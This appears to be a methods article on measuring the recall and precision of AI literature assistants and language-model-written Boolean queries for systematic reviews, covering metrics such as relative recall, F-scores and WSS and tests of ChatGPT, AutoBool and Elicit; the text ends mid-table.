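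Sometimes the search tool limits how many results can be counted. Google Scholar showed users no more than 1,000 results, and Bramer and colleagues found that another 45 included studies matched the searches but ranked too low to appear. Recall would have been 80% if those studies had been shown.

Many assistants also screen what they retrieve. Suppose the model keeps seven of the nine zinc studies it retrieved and 28 of the 40 on back pain. Recall after screening falls to 70% and 28%. Dividing instead by the number of studies the search retrieved gives 78% and 70%, which measure screening alone. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of software research, reports an estimated screening recall of 98.6%, with a warning that this covers only papers the searches returned.

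If a model can answer "maybe", the tester has to decide how to count those answers. For example, a model might accept seven of the nine retrieved zinc studies, reject one and mark one "maybe". Its screening recall is 78% if the tester counts the "maybe" as a miss and 89% if a person would check and accept that study. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) leaves such papers out of the calculation, which here gives seven out of eight, or 88%. Under that rule, a model can raise its score by answering "maybe" to every hard case.

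If five of the ten "wrong" back-pain papers are follow-up reports of included trials whose main reports the assistant missed, giving them full credit raises recall on back pain to 45% and precision to 90%. With half credit, recall is 42.5% and precision is 85%. Full credit makes more sense for a reviewer, who can trace the main report from the follow-up, than for a doctor who will read only what the assistant returned.

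### Averaging reviews or pooling studies

A tester can report a single recall figure for both reviews by averaging their recalls, 90% and 40%, to get 65%. The tester can also pool the studies and divide the 49 found by the 110 included, which gives 45%. Averaging gives each review equal weight, while pooling gives the back-pain review ten times the weight of the zinc review. The table shows recall under each method.

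| What the tester counts | Zinc | Back pain | Average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All included studies, 50 results | 90% | 40% | 65% | 45% |
| Only studies with a DOI | 90% | 50% | 70% | 54% |
| Only studies in the index | 100% | 67% | 83% | 71% |
| All studies, first 10 results | 60% | 9% | 35% | 14% |
| All studies, 200 results | 90% | 55% | 73% | 58% |
| All studies, after the assistant's screening | 70% | 28% | 49% | 32% |
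| All studies, full credit for second articles | 90% | 45% | 68% | 49% |

Average recall across questions is closer than pooled recall to what a user can expect on a new question. Pooled recall can be high even when a search does badly on one review. In *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006) tested Cochrane's filter for randomised trials on the included studies of 105 reviews. The fullest version found 1,422 of the 1,456 trials that were in MEDLINE, a pooled recall of 98%. It found every such trial in 86 of the reviews, but a single review accounted for ten of the 34 misses.

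### Relative recall

True recall requires the total number of relevant studies, which nobody knows. Relative recall replaces it with the number that several searches found between them, as tests with pooled results do:

```
relative recall = relevant studies this search found
                  / relevant studies all the searches found together
```

Suppose a second assistant finds 30 of the back-pain studies, and 20 of them are among the first assistant's 40. Together they find 50, so the first assistant has a relative recall of 80%, twice its recall against the review. Relative recall is never lower than true recall, because its denominator leaves out any studies that every search missed. If both assistants had returned the same 40 studies, each would have had a relative recall of 100%.

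A review's included studies also come from searches of databases, registers and reference lists, and from letters to experts. Recall against a review is therefore relative recall too, although the searches are far more thorough. Sampson and colleagues compared their 98% with an earlier estimate of 80% for the same filter, which came from hand searching, in which people read journals issue by issue to find every trial. They suspected that the earlier figure counted trials absent from MEDLINE. When they also counted such trials, their own result fell to about 70%. Their test probably also favoured the filter, because they chose only reviews that had used it, and those reviews were less likely to include trials that the filter missed. Most of the reviews also searched CENTRAL, which limits this bias.

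Reviewers can use relative recall to check a query before any list of included studies exists. Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, describe a method that needs only a database's ordinary search box. The team first collects studies it knows to be relevant, called benchmark studies, from earlier reviews, colleagues and citations, preferably without using the databases it plans to search. It joins their identifiers with OR and looks them up in the database. If an identifier finds nothing, the team searches for the title, since the identifier may be wrong. It removes any studies the database really lacks and then combines the two searches:

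```
A = the draft query
B = identifier 1 OR identifier 2 OR identifier 3 ...

A AND B    benchmark studies that the query finds
B NOT A    benchmark studies that the query misses

relative recall = records in (A AND B) / records in B
```

If the zinc team knows of 12 relevant trials, PubMed holds ten of them and the draft query finds eight of those ten, relative recall is 80%. The team reads the two missed abstracts, adds their terms to the query and runs the check again. The two trials absent from PubMed don't count against the query, but they show that the team needs another source.

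The result depends on whether the known studies are typical, which Lagisz and colleagues say nobody can check objectively. Well-known trials may be easier to find than the rest. The check is harder to run on literature assistants, because a tool without Boolean search can't combine A and B. The tester has to export its results and match them separately. Few teams report doing the check even for ordinary queries. Lagisz and colleagues looked at 100 systematic reviews and 100 Cochrane protocols from 2022, and one review and one protocol mentioned such a test.

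### Scores that include the reading

The back-pain reviewers screened 3,000 records from all their sources. These contained all 100 included studies by definition, since the reviewers found them there. The number needed to read is the number of records someone must screen to find one included study, or 1 divided by precision. It is 30 for the reviewers and 1.25 for the assistant. Real reviews often require screening more records per included study. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) cites a median of 2,928 records to screen, of which about 1% are included, or roughly 100 records per included study.

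This number is easy to convert into hours, but it takes no account of missed studies. The F1 score combines both concerns in one figure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The general version, Fβ, treats recall as β times as important as precision:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Fβ = (1 + β²) × included studies found
     / (β² × all included studies + papers returned)
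```

For back pain, the assistant has an F1 of 0.53 and the reviewers' search has 0.06, even though the assistant missed 60 studies and the reviewers missed none. The assistant still scores higher when recall is weighted more heavily, with an F2 of 0.44 against 0.15 and an F3 of 0.42 against 0.26. The reviewers' search scores higher only when β exceeds about 4.4.

In real searches, a filter that misses many relevant studies can have a higher F-measure than one that finds nearly all of them. *Development and Validation of Filters for the Retrieval of Studies* compares MEDLINE filters for studies of clinical examination. A filter that found 98% of the studies got an F-measure of 0.26 out of 100, while one that found 51% got 1.42. F1 is more useful when recall is nearly equal. In *CARF* (2026), three versions of a screening model found 159 or 160 of 166 eligible studies, but their F1 scores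 were 0.719, 0.632 and 0.492 because they wrongly accepted 119, 178 and 325 papers. Reviewers can judge the extra reading more directly from those counts than from F1.

For tools that sort records before people screen them, researchers usually report work saved over sampling (WSS):

```
WSS at recall r = records left unread / all records − (1 − r)
```

Suppose a tool sorts the 3,000 back-pain records and a reviewer reaches the 95th included study after reading 1,200, leaving 60% of the records unread. Reading a random 95% of the records would also find 95% of the studies on average and save 5% of the work, so the formula subtracts 5 percentage points. WSS at 95% recall is 0.55.

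The tester can calculate this score only because the relevant studies are already known. In a live review, nobody knows when the 95th study has appeared, so the team has to stop earlier or later. The score also varies with the share of relevant papers in the pile. Kusa (2024), in *Automated Eligibility Screening and its Evaluation*, proposes a rescaled version that equals the share of irrelevant records left unread, here 1,795 of 2,900, or 62%. Chance also affects the score. In *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026), seven identical runs of a simple classifier on one review of statins gave WSS scores that differed by up to 0.144 on the same portion of the data.

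The most informative pair of measures for a systematic review is recall against all included studies and the number needed to read, reported separately. WSS is useful for comparing tools that order records for screening, but it doesn't account for studies the search missed. F1 is a poor guide for reviewers because it gives a missed trial and an irrelevant abstract equal weight. Research Synthesis Methods, a journal that publishes tests of AI in reviews, asks authors for established measures such as sensitivity and number needed to read, and accepts new ones only alongside these.

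### Where the 95% target comes from

Testers often treat 95% recall as the pass mark. The custom goes back to a 2006 paper by Cohen, Hersh and colleagues. *Reducing workload in systematic review preparation using automated citation classification* tested an automatic classifier on 15 drug reviews, measured WSS at 95% recall, and found a saving in 11 of them. According to Kusa, almost 40 later publications used WSS, and studies of medical screening typically kept the 95% level. Kusa's reason is that this level preserves a satisfactory review, but that is the claim that needs to be justified.

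Other fields and tools use different recall figures. Lawyers searching documents for a court case commonly accept 80%. *Translation and validation of PubMed and Embase search filters*, written for first-aid guidelines, uses 85% as the acceptable recall for filters. Martin, Simon and Fox (2026) report in *Performance Metrics for AI in SLRs* that Cochrane's classifier for recognising randomised trials reaches 99%. They found no numerical threshold in the guidance of the agencies that assess health technologies. *Using text mining for study identification in systematic reviews* describes evaluations that aimed to find every relevant study.

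A 95% recall target works well enough for comparing screening tools, but it is a weak guarantee of safety. It usually applies only to the records a search retrieved. If a query finds 88% of the studies, the median Klerings gives, and a tool keeps 95% of those, the review includes 84%. The target also treats every study as equally valuable, an objection raised in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, although large, good trials often dominate the result. With fewer than 20 included studies, missing even one brings recall below 95%, so meeting the target requires finding them all.

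Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, surveyed 92 people, who mostly expected searches to have a recall between 85% and 95%. The survey helped to set the minimum sensitivity in CESAR, a Cochrane study that will try AI tools in about 15 review updates. CESAR will drop a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of its confidence interval is below 95%. Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, writes that there is still no agreement on what counts as good enough.

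### How little a small test can show

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true recall values that fit a test result reasonably well. This assumes the included studies are a random sample of those the assistant might have to find. The intervals below use the Wilson method, which works well for small samples.

| Included studies found | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
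| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

An assistant that finds 18 of 20 studies might usually miss anywhere from 3% to almost a third of the evidence. Even finding all 20 gives a range of 84% to 100% for recall, so a review of that size can't establish 95% recall. That would take 73 studies with none missed. Sampson and colleagues recommend testing a search filter on about 100 studies, which they calculate gives a range of roughly 82% to 94% when recall is 90%.

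*Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a software review, accepted its query because it found 14 of 15 known papers (93%), above a threshold of 80%. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 70% to 99%, so the check didn't show that the query met the threshold.

CESAR's rule could also depend on one study if applied to a single review with 20 studies. A tool that found 18 of them would be kept because its upper limit is 97%, while one that found 17 would be removed because its upper limit is just under 95%. The rule is meant to remove tools that are clearly too weak, so passing it doesn't show that a tool reaches 95% recall.

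Testing on several reviews raises another problem, because recall varies between them. If the invented test included two more reviews, one where the assistant finds 15 of 20 studies and one where it finds 22 of 40, the four recalls would be 90%, 40%, 75% and 55%, with an average of 65%. The usual interval for an average of four values (the t-interval) runs from 30% to 100%, which is too wide to be of much use in predicting how the assistant will do on a fifth question. Pooling all 170 studies gives a recall of 51% and a much narrower interval, 43% to 58%. But that calculation wrongly treats the 170 studies as independent. The assistant can miss dozens of studies at once if it misunderstands the back-pain question, which accounts for 100 of the 170.

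## Database queries written by language models

Reviewers can give a language model their review's question or title, have it write a Boolean query, and run that query in PubMed themselves, rather than asking a literature assistant for papers. The search is then as repeatable as any other Boolean search. However, a model given the same title twice often writes two different queries, so a team has to save the one it ran.

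### How a query loses studies

One review that researchers often use for testing asked how many autopsies find thyroid cancer. A short query for it might look like this:

```
("thyroid carcinoma" OR "papillary thyroid cancer")
AND (autopsy OR necropsy)
AND (prevalence OR incidence)
```

*Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the abstract of a relevant study, which found ten "occult carcinomas of the thyroid gland" in 274 autopsies. The abstract contains neither phrase from the first line of ChatGPT's query, so the query would probably miss the study. The reviewers' own query avoided this by accepting "thyroid" together with any of about a dozen words for a growth, such as "carcinomas" or "nodule", anywhere in the title or abstract.

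The subject heading "Thyroid Neoplasms" would also help, but models often invent headings. With the best prompt in the 2023 tests, ChatGPT wrote about three headings per query, and 55% of them did not exist in MeSH. An invented heading matches nothing, so the query misses any paper that only the real heading would have found. Wang and colleagues found no strong link between the share of invented headings and search quality, probably because free-text words in the same line often made up for them.

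A misplaced AND can exclude relevant papers. If it replaces OR between "autopsy" and "necropsy", the query returns only papers that contain both words. Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation*, report a worse case from a review of autopsy studies. GPT-3.5 added a line requiring "meta-analysis" or "systematic review", presumably because the review's title contained "meta-analysis". The reviewers wanted original studies, which rarely use either term. GPT-3.5's query returned three records, none relevant, while the human query returned 198 and found about three quarters of the relevant studies.

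In *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025) used the same prompt to have ten models write a search query for a review of rabies vaccination. The human-written query had a recall of 95%, compared with 82% for OpenAI's o1 and 62% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4 and two smaller models restricted the search to reviews and found nothing. Wang and colleagues chose this topic because the results varied so much, so results for other topics probably vary less.

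### What human queries achieve

The usual benchmark for human queries is Klerings's median recall of 88% at a precision of 2%, but one person's query can differ a lot from another's. *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies* (Dullea, Carrigan and colleagues, 2026) compared three librarians, each with more than 20 years of experience, on 12 reviews at an Irish health agency. One librarian searched in the conventional way, with a colleague checking the query. The other two could use only words and headings that a text-mining tool had counted in papers already known to be relevant. The conventional query usually had the highest recall, but for a review of tools for costing disease outbreaks it found 58% of the included studies, while the other two queries found 84% and 39%. Dullea and colleagues counted included studies that were absent from MEDLINE, which lowers all three figures.

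The recall of human-written queries also varies between test collections. In the 2025 tests by Wang and colleagues, human queries reached 84% recall on the CLEF TAR reviews from 2017 and 2018, but 72% on the Seed Collection, which contains 40 topics from the work of one Australian search specialist. A model's recall is therefore hard to interpret without the human figure for the same reviews.

### Prompted and fine-tuned models

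Klerings reports an average recall of 4% to 31.6% for general models that wrote queries without examples or further training, and 15% to 43.6% in newer studies.

Even the newer range understates what the better models could do by 2025. Both ends of that range match the results Wang and colleagues got with a GPT-3.5 model from November 2023. With the same three prompts, o1 found between 32% and 65% of the relevant papers, depending on the prompt and the collection. Other models did far worse, and GPT-4 found only 3% to 6% in the Seed Collection.

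Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task, gave much higher recall in two pilot studies that Klerings describes. Adam and colleagues reached 91.83% recall at a precision of 0.15%, and Pourreza and colleagues reached 96.76% at 0.03%. The table shows the reading time these precisions imply, at half a minute per record. It also includes a baseline that Wang and colleagues used in 2023, an older statistical method that picks search terms by how often they occur in known relevant papers.

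| Query writer | Recall | Precision | Records to read per relevant paper | Reading time per relevant paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human searchers, typical | 88% | 2% | 50 | 25 minutes |
| Adam and colleagues | 92% | 0.15% | 667 | 5.6 hours |
| Pourreza and colleagues | 97% | 0.03% | 3,333 | 28 hours |
| Statistical method, on CLEF TAR | 91% | 0.02% | about 5,000 | about 42 hours |

If a search found 20 relevant papers at a precision of 0.03%, one person would need about 560 hours to read the records, and two reviewers would need twice that in total. High recall with that much reading is not much of an achievement, since the statistical method had a similar result without a language model. These queries would be practical only if software did most of the screening, and the final recall would then depend on how many studies the software wrongly rejected.

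### The dispute over the ChatGPT results

In a 2023 study that many later papers cite, Wang and colleagues tested the version of ChatGPT available in January 2023 through its website. Some prompts contained only an instruction and the review's title, and others added an example of a good query. A third kind led the model through four steps. ChatGPT extracted terms from a known relevant study, sorted them into conditions, treatments and study designs, joined them into a query, and then refined the query and added subject headings.

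ChatGPT's queries were more precise than the human ones but found far fewer relevant papers. Their best recall on CLEF TAR was 50%, against 83% for the human queries. Wang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT might suit rapid reviews, where teams accept missing some studies to save time.

Klerings identifies two later studies, by Adam and colleagues and by Staudinger and colleagues, that tried the same approach and got worse results. Staudinger and colleagues ran each prompt five or ten times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models. Their best recall on CLEF TAR was 15%, and they considered none of the results reliable enough for systematic reviews. The brackets were wrong in 1,771 of the 11,200 queries.

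Wang and colleagues replied in 2025 that the replication had left out parts of their method. In their 2023 study, they had discarded malformed queries and asked ChatGPT for new ones, whereas Staudinger and colleagues ran whatever the model produced. The original study had also tested whether ChatGPT could refine existing queries, which the replication did not. For the reply, Wang and colleagues checked each query's syntax and ran it in PubMed. If it returned no records or more than a million, the model tried again, up to 20 times.

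The table compares recall in the three studies. The 2024 and 2025 columns are for the same GPT-3.5 model.

| Prompt | Test collection | Original, 2023 | Replication, 2024 | Rerun, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence with the title | CLEF TAR | 13% | 8% | 34% |
| Instructions plus an example query | CLEF TAR | 50% | 14% | 51% |
| One sentence with the title | Seed Collection | 5% | 15% | 30% |
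| Instructions plus an example query | Seed Collection | 13% | 21% | 29% |
| Four steps from a known study | Seed Collection | 52% | 4% | 64% |

Wang and colleagues are right about malformed queries. A person who gets an error or an empty list from PubMed will ask the model again, and can spot the problem without an answer key. The replication therefore underestimates what a persistent user would get. It also did better than the original study on the Seed Collection with the simpler prompts, so its results were not always worse.

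Their defence of the four-step method is weaker. The result depends heavily on which known study the model starts from. Staudinger and colleagues chose one at random, while Wang and colleagues reported the one whose query scored best. Reviewers can't do this, because they can't tell which query is best until they know which studies are relevant. Wang and colleagues acknowledged the problem and tried a version reviewers could use. They ran the four steps on every known study and joined the resulting queries with OR. With GPT-3.5, recall rose to 74%, about the same as for human queries, but precision fell to 0.02%.

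Two features of the test collections affect all three studies. The newer models may have trained on both collections, and Wang and colleagues could not say whether the better results in 2025 came from better models or from memorised test data. The answer keys also favour the human queries, because reviewers had judged only the papers that their own searches found. In 2023, Wang and colleagues examined six reviews where even the best of ten ChatGPT queries had lower recall and lower precision than the human query. More than 94.8% of the papers those ChatGPT queries returned were unjudged, and the test counted them all as irrelevant, although some may have been relevant.

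Repeating the same prompt can also change the result. When Wang and colleagues ran the four-step prompt ten times in 2023 with the same starting study, recall for some reviews ranged from 0% to 100%.

### Training a model on search results

To fine-tune a model in the usual way, developers need good queries for it to imitate, and they have few. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBool*, avoided this by using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and shifts towards what scored well. The model wrote four queries for each review title. Software ran them in PubMed, compared the results with the papers the review had cited, and calculated a score:

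```
score = M × recall + M × recall^α × log₁₀₁(1 + 100 × precision)
```

The constant M sets the size of the reward, and α determines how much precision counts when recall is low. The logarithm makes small gains in precision matter when precision is poor. With α at 1 and recall at 90%, raising precision from 2% to 4% increases the reward about as much as raising recall by eight points. The formula also scores a query with 70% recall and 3% precision slightly higher than one with 85% recall and 0.3% precision. Some reviewers would prefer the second query, so the formula may itself limit recall.

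Wang and colleagues mainly trained Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to run locally. They trained on 32,794 reviews published up to October 2021 and tested on 1,000 published after 1 November 2024, later than the model's training data. The table shows the prompt with the highest recall for each model.

| Model | Average recall | Queries with recall above 90% | Average precision | Average records returned |
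|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 9% | 6.4% | 440 |
| o3 | 69% | 32% | 6.1% | 552 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 35% | 7% | 4.0% | 514 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 70% | 32% | 3.0% | 732 |

Training doubled the small model's recall, bringing it slightly above o3's. Wang and colleagues present this as a success for a model perhaps a hundredth of the size. But o3 had no special training, found nearly as many papers and was twice as precise, so a reviewer with access to both would have little reason to prefer the small one. The small model is useful for organisations that can't send their questions to an outside company. A trained version of Llama 3.1, a larger open model, reached 74% recall, but its training sometimes collapsed and did not recover.

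On CLEF TAR, the trained model came within 1% of the recall of the human queries while returning about a seventeenth as many records. However, the CLEF TAR reviews used were all about the accuracy of diagnostic tests, and the underlying model may have seen them. The trained model did worse than the human queries on the Seed Collection. The 1,000 recent reviews have no human queries for comparison.

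The answer key for the recent reviews is also less exact than a list of included studies, because it consists of the PubMed papers that each review cites in its results section.

The trained model's queries also varied widely around their 70% average. About a third found more than 90% of the papers, but more than half found 80% or less. A review team can't tell from a query alone how well it will perform, but the team can run the relative-recall check described earlier and rewrite the query if the result is poor.

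When Klerings wrote in 2025, the fine-tuned systems were pilots, with no finished tool for others to use. Anyone can now try one trained query writer, ielab's *AutoBool*, on a public demonstration page. In *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search*, Tay (2026) still judged model-written queries too unreliable to replace expert searchers, although he credited AutoBool with narrowing the gap on some collections. The most recent general model in any of these tests is o3, from April 2025, and newer models may well do better.

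### Splitting the task into steps

In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026) report higher recall from a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, with no further training. Over four prompts, the model turns the review's objective into PICO elements, picks out the main concepts, lists synonyms, spellings and abbreviations for each, and sorts the terms into groups. A paper must match at least one term from every group. Because the model returns lists instead of a finished query, software can add the brackets and operators.

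Nasser and colleagues tested two versions of a query-writing method on 81 reviews. The simpler version used PICO elements that another team's model had written. Its average recall was 62%, with 35 queries finding every paper and 18 finding none. In the full version, GPT-4o-mini wrote an objective from the review's title and abstract, then extracted the PICO elements itself. Average recall rose to 87%, with 62 queries finding every paper and three finding none.

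Both versions used chained prompts, so the gain came from stating the question better. Nasser and colleagues examined five queries with recall below 50%, and in three of them the model had misstated the review's objective. When they replaced the misstated objectives by hand with those from the reviews' protocols, all three queries found every paper. This suggests that reviewers should give a model their protocol, or at least a full objective, instead of a title.

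The 87% figure is probably too optimistic, mainly because of how Nasser and colleagues chose the 81 reviews. They dropped every review whose search returned more than 1,000 records, because PubMed's interface limits how many records one request can fetch. At the 2% precision typical of searches written by people, a search that finds 20 relevant studies returns 1,000 records, so this filter removed many ordinary reviews and probably most large ones. They also dropped reviews whose searches produced technical errors, and kept only reviews published between 2012 and 2016, which GPT-4o-mini may have seen in training.

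The model also had an advantage that no review team has, because a review's abstract is written after the review is finished. The abstract may name the treatments, patient groups and study types that the reviewers found, and a model that reads it can put those words into the query.

Nasser and colleagues did not report precision, arguing that their screening software handles irrelevant records later. The limit of 1,000 records suggests that the reading load was modest for these reviews. The load for broader topics is unknown, and a query with a long list of synonyms for every concept could return far more records.

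### Models as checkers of human queries

Reviewers can also write the query themselves and ask a model to look for mistakes, as a second librarian does in a PRESS check. Klerings found only two studies of this. Hill and colleagues used a random error generator to put typing mistakes and wrong operators into six search strategies. The models found between 75% and 93% of the errors, and human checkers found 93%. The models did much worse at repairs. Two of the six improved strategies ChatGPT proposed could be run, compared with one of Claude's and none of Gemini's.

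Gitman and colleagues deleted a concept from each of 16 search strategies, such as every term for observational studies. ChatGPT identified the gap and suggested plausible terms to fill it, but nobody ran the repaired queries to see how many studies they would recover. Klerings thinks models could help spot gross errors and suggest extra free-text words. A missing synonym that only a specialist would know is harder to notice than a missing bracket, and Klerings notes that planted errors may not resemble the ones librarians make.

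Asking a model to improve a sound query is riskier. In 2023, Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to improve the human queries from CLEF TAR, telling it that they retrieved too many irrelevant papers and too few relevant ones. ChatGPT's versions were almost four times as precise, but recall fell from 83% to 51%. Nine other models did the same task in the 2025 rerun, and recall fell from 84% to between 25% and 71%.

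## Reference lists returned by search platforms and chatbots

Many people skip the Boolean query, type a question into Elicit, Consensus or ChatGPT, and take the list of papers it returns. Testers have compared such lists with published reviews. Elicit's average recall was 39.5% in one test in early 2025 and 95.0% in another reported in 2026. Both figures may be right, because the testers counted different things.

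### Elicit on four reviews in early 2025

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, used Elicit to look for the studies in four reviews. One was an umbrella review (a review of reviews) on the harms of vaping in young people, and another was a scoping review (a map of the research on a topic) on economic studies of physical-activity programmes in the UK. The other two were Cochrane reviews, one on drugs that widen blood vessels in fertility treatment and one on implants versus the patient's own tissue for breast reconstruction. Golder was an author of the vaping and physical-activity reviews.

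Lau and Golder ran the tests between 24 February and 11 March 2025 in the Review mode of Elicit Pro. Elicit had launched its systematic-review product on 20 February, four days before the tests began. For each review, they turned its question into a single query. Elicit collected the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant, and a model screened them against criteria that Lau and Golder had edited to match the review's own. When Elicit accepted a paper that the review did not include, Lau and Golder asked the original reviewers whether it qualified.

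After screening, Elicit's recall ranged from 25.5% for physical activity to 69.2% for fertility treatment and averaged 39.5%. The original searches averaged 94.5%, partly because recall was measured against the studies each review had included plus the few that only Elicit found. The original searches could therefore miss only those few.

Elicit may have been improving. Lau and Golder cite a test from April 2023 by Bernard and colleagues, in which Elicit found three of the 17 studies in an umbrella review (17.6%). Lau and Golder's own four results, calculated in the same way, range from 24.0% to 66.7%.

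### Where Elicit lost the studies

Lau and Golder sorted the studies that Elicit missed into those it never retrieved and those it retrieved but screened out. The table is calculated from their counts.

| Review | Eligible studies | Among Elicit's 500 papers | Left after Elicit's screening | Found by the original search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping | 58 | 27 (47%) | 16 (28%) | 56 (97%) |
| Physical activity | 51 | 24 (47%) | 13 (25%) | 50 (98%) |
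| Fertility treatment | 52 | 40 (77%) | 36 (69%) | 48 (92%) |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 24 (53%) | 16 (36%) | 41 (91%) |
| All four | 206 | 115 (56%) | 81 (39%) | 195 (95%) |

Elicit missed 125 eligible studies. It never retrieved 91 of them and wrongly screened out the other 34, so nearly three quarters of these misses happened during the search. The true number of eligible studies could be slightly higher, because nobody checked the papers that Elicit rejected and that the original reviewers had never seen.

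Gaps in the index explain only a small part of the loss. Lau and Golder looked up the 91 studies in Semantic Scholar, which they describe as the source Elicit searches, and found 76 of them. If Elicit had retrieved all 76, its recall before screening would have been 93%. Some of the 76 may have been unavailable to Elicit, since it advertised a collection of 126 million papers, just over half as many as Semantic Scholar now holds. Paywalls don't explain much either, because 51 of the 76 were open access.

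Elicit's limit of 500 papers probably mattered for two of the reviews. The physical-activity team read 4,868 titles and abstracts and the breast-reconstruction team read 6,308, roughly ten times as many as Elicit returned. The limit can't explain the vaping result, because the original search found 56 eligible reviews in only 381 records, while Elicit's 500 papers contained 27. The original team had the advantage of searching KSR Evidence, a database that holds only systematic reviews, whereas Elicit had to pick out the reviews from the rest of the vaping literature.

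Lau and Golder suggest that Elicit is better suited to drug questions because these have clear-cut terms and inclusion rules. That fits the fertility result. Their physical activity question was about programmes that UK local authorities could fund or provide. The abstract of an economic study of a cycling scheme seldom mentions whether a local authority could fund it, so a system that compares the question with abstracts has little information for judging whether the study is relevant.

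### Why Elicit's precision looked so high

Lau and Golder report an average precision of 41.8% for Elicit, which they call impressively high, and 7.55% for the original searches. But they calculated Elicit's precision from the papers left after its screening, and the original searches' precision from all the records found before screening. A fairer comparison uses the 500 papers Elicit had before screening. The Elicit figures below are again calculated from Lau and Golder's counts.

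| Review | Records from the original search | Precision of the original search | Precision of Elicit's 500 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping | 381 | 14.7% | 5.4% |
| Physical activity | 4,868 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Fertility treatment | 347 | 13.8% | 8.0% |
| Breast reconstruction | 6,308 | 0.65% | 4.8% |

On average, Elicit's precision before screening is 5.75%, a little below that of the original searches. Elicit is more precise on the two broad topics, where the original teams accepted thousands of irrelevant records to find almost everything, and less precise on the other two. However, the fertility review updates an earlier version, so its 347 records may come only from the latest search, which would make the original search look more precise than it was.

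Elicit users see the screened papers, so 41.8% is a useful figure for someone who wants a quick first look at a topic. It does not show whether Elicit searches more precisely than a librarian.

### Eligible studies that only Elicit found

Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the original searches had missed: two for vaping, one for physical activity and four for each Cochrane review. All four fertility trials and one of the vaping reviews were absent from both MEDLINE and Embase. The other vaping review was a report. The physical-activity study was in PsycINFO, a psychology database the team had searched, but their filter for economic studies excluded it.

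These additional studies took little effort to find. Elicit accepted 191 papers across the four topics, and the reviews already included 70 of them. Gaining the 11 new studies would have meant checking the other 121 papers, or 11 per study, while the original searches required checking about 61 records for each study they found. This is the test's best evidence for using Elicit after a conventional search. Lau and Golder also recommend using it before one, for example to estimate the cost of a review or to collect known studies for checking a draft query.

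### 95% recall on 888 Cochrane reviews

Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues tested Elicit on a much larger scale in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, an abstract for a conference in November 2026. They ran the titles of 888 open-access Cochrane reviews as semantic searches and checked whether the results contained each review's included studies. Average recall was 95.0%, and for most reviews Elicit found every study that was counted. Elicit had reported the same figure for the same number of reviews when it launched a new version of its systematic-review product on 6 May 2026, so the test took place before then.

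| | Lau and Golder | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of test | 24 February to 11 March 2025 | Not stated, but before 6 May 2026 |
| Product | Elicit Pro, Review mode | Semantic search, version not stated |
| Reviews | Four, two of them from Cochrane | 888, all from Cochrane |
| Studies counted | 206, about 52 per review | 7,532, about 8.5 per review |
| Query | One question written from the review's PICO | The review's title |
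| Answer key | All included publications, plus 11 found only by Elicit | Included studies with a working DOI |
| Papers returned | 500 per review | Not stated |
| Stage | After screening | Before screening |
| Testers | Two university researchers | Four Elicit and four Pfizer employees |

Several of these differences favour the 2026 result, and Lau and Golder's counts show how much some of them matter. Their average recall is 39.5% after screening but 56% before it, and 65% for the two Cochrane reviews alone. The last figure is very rough because it comes from only two reviews, but it is the closest match to what Tang and colleagues measured, and it leaves a gap of 30 points.

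The restriction to studies with a DOI could explain some of the gap, since studies without one tend to be harder to find. Tang and colleagues don't state how many studies they left out. If they left out a fifth, Elicit's recall over all included studies would be 86% if it found half of those and 76% if it found none. Elicit doesn't mention the restriction in its launch post and gives the figure as the share of studies in the final review.

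Review size also matters, because a fixed number of results covers small reviews more easily, and Tang and colleagues weighted every review equally in the average.

Neither the abstract nor the launch post gives the most important missing detail, the number of results within which a study counted as found. Elicit published a longer evaluation, covering 994 Cochrane reviews, on the day of the launch. The 2026 product can gather up to 40,000 papers for a review, and how good a given recall is depends heavily on how many results were counted. The table assumes 8.5 included studies per review and a recall of 95%.

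| Papers returned per review | Precision | Papers to read per included study |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6% | 62 |
| 5,000 | 0.16% | 620 |
| 40,000 | 0.02% | about 5,000 |

With 500 papers and given only a title, Elicit would have higher recall than a typical human query at nearly the same precision. With 40,000 papers, it would do about as well as the older statistical method for choosing search terms.

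### A later Elicit test with stated cut-offs

Elicit published another test in July 2026, this time giving the cut-offs. It used BioASQ, a yearly challenge in which biomedical experts write questions and list papers that are sufficient to answer them. The test covered 5,486 questions, with a median of six listed papers. Elicit sent each question to its own semantic search and to Consensus, and had a language model write keyword queries for Semantic Scholar, Google Scholar and OpenAlex. It also tested OpenAlex's semantic search, which did worse than its keyword search. The table shows average recall.

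| System | First 10 results | First 20 | First 50 | First 100 | First 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
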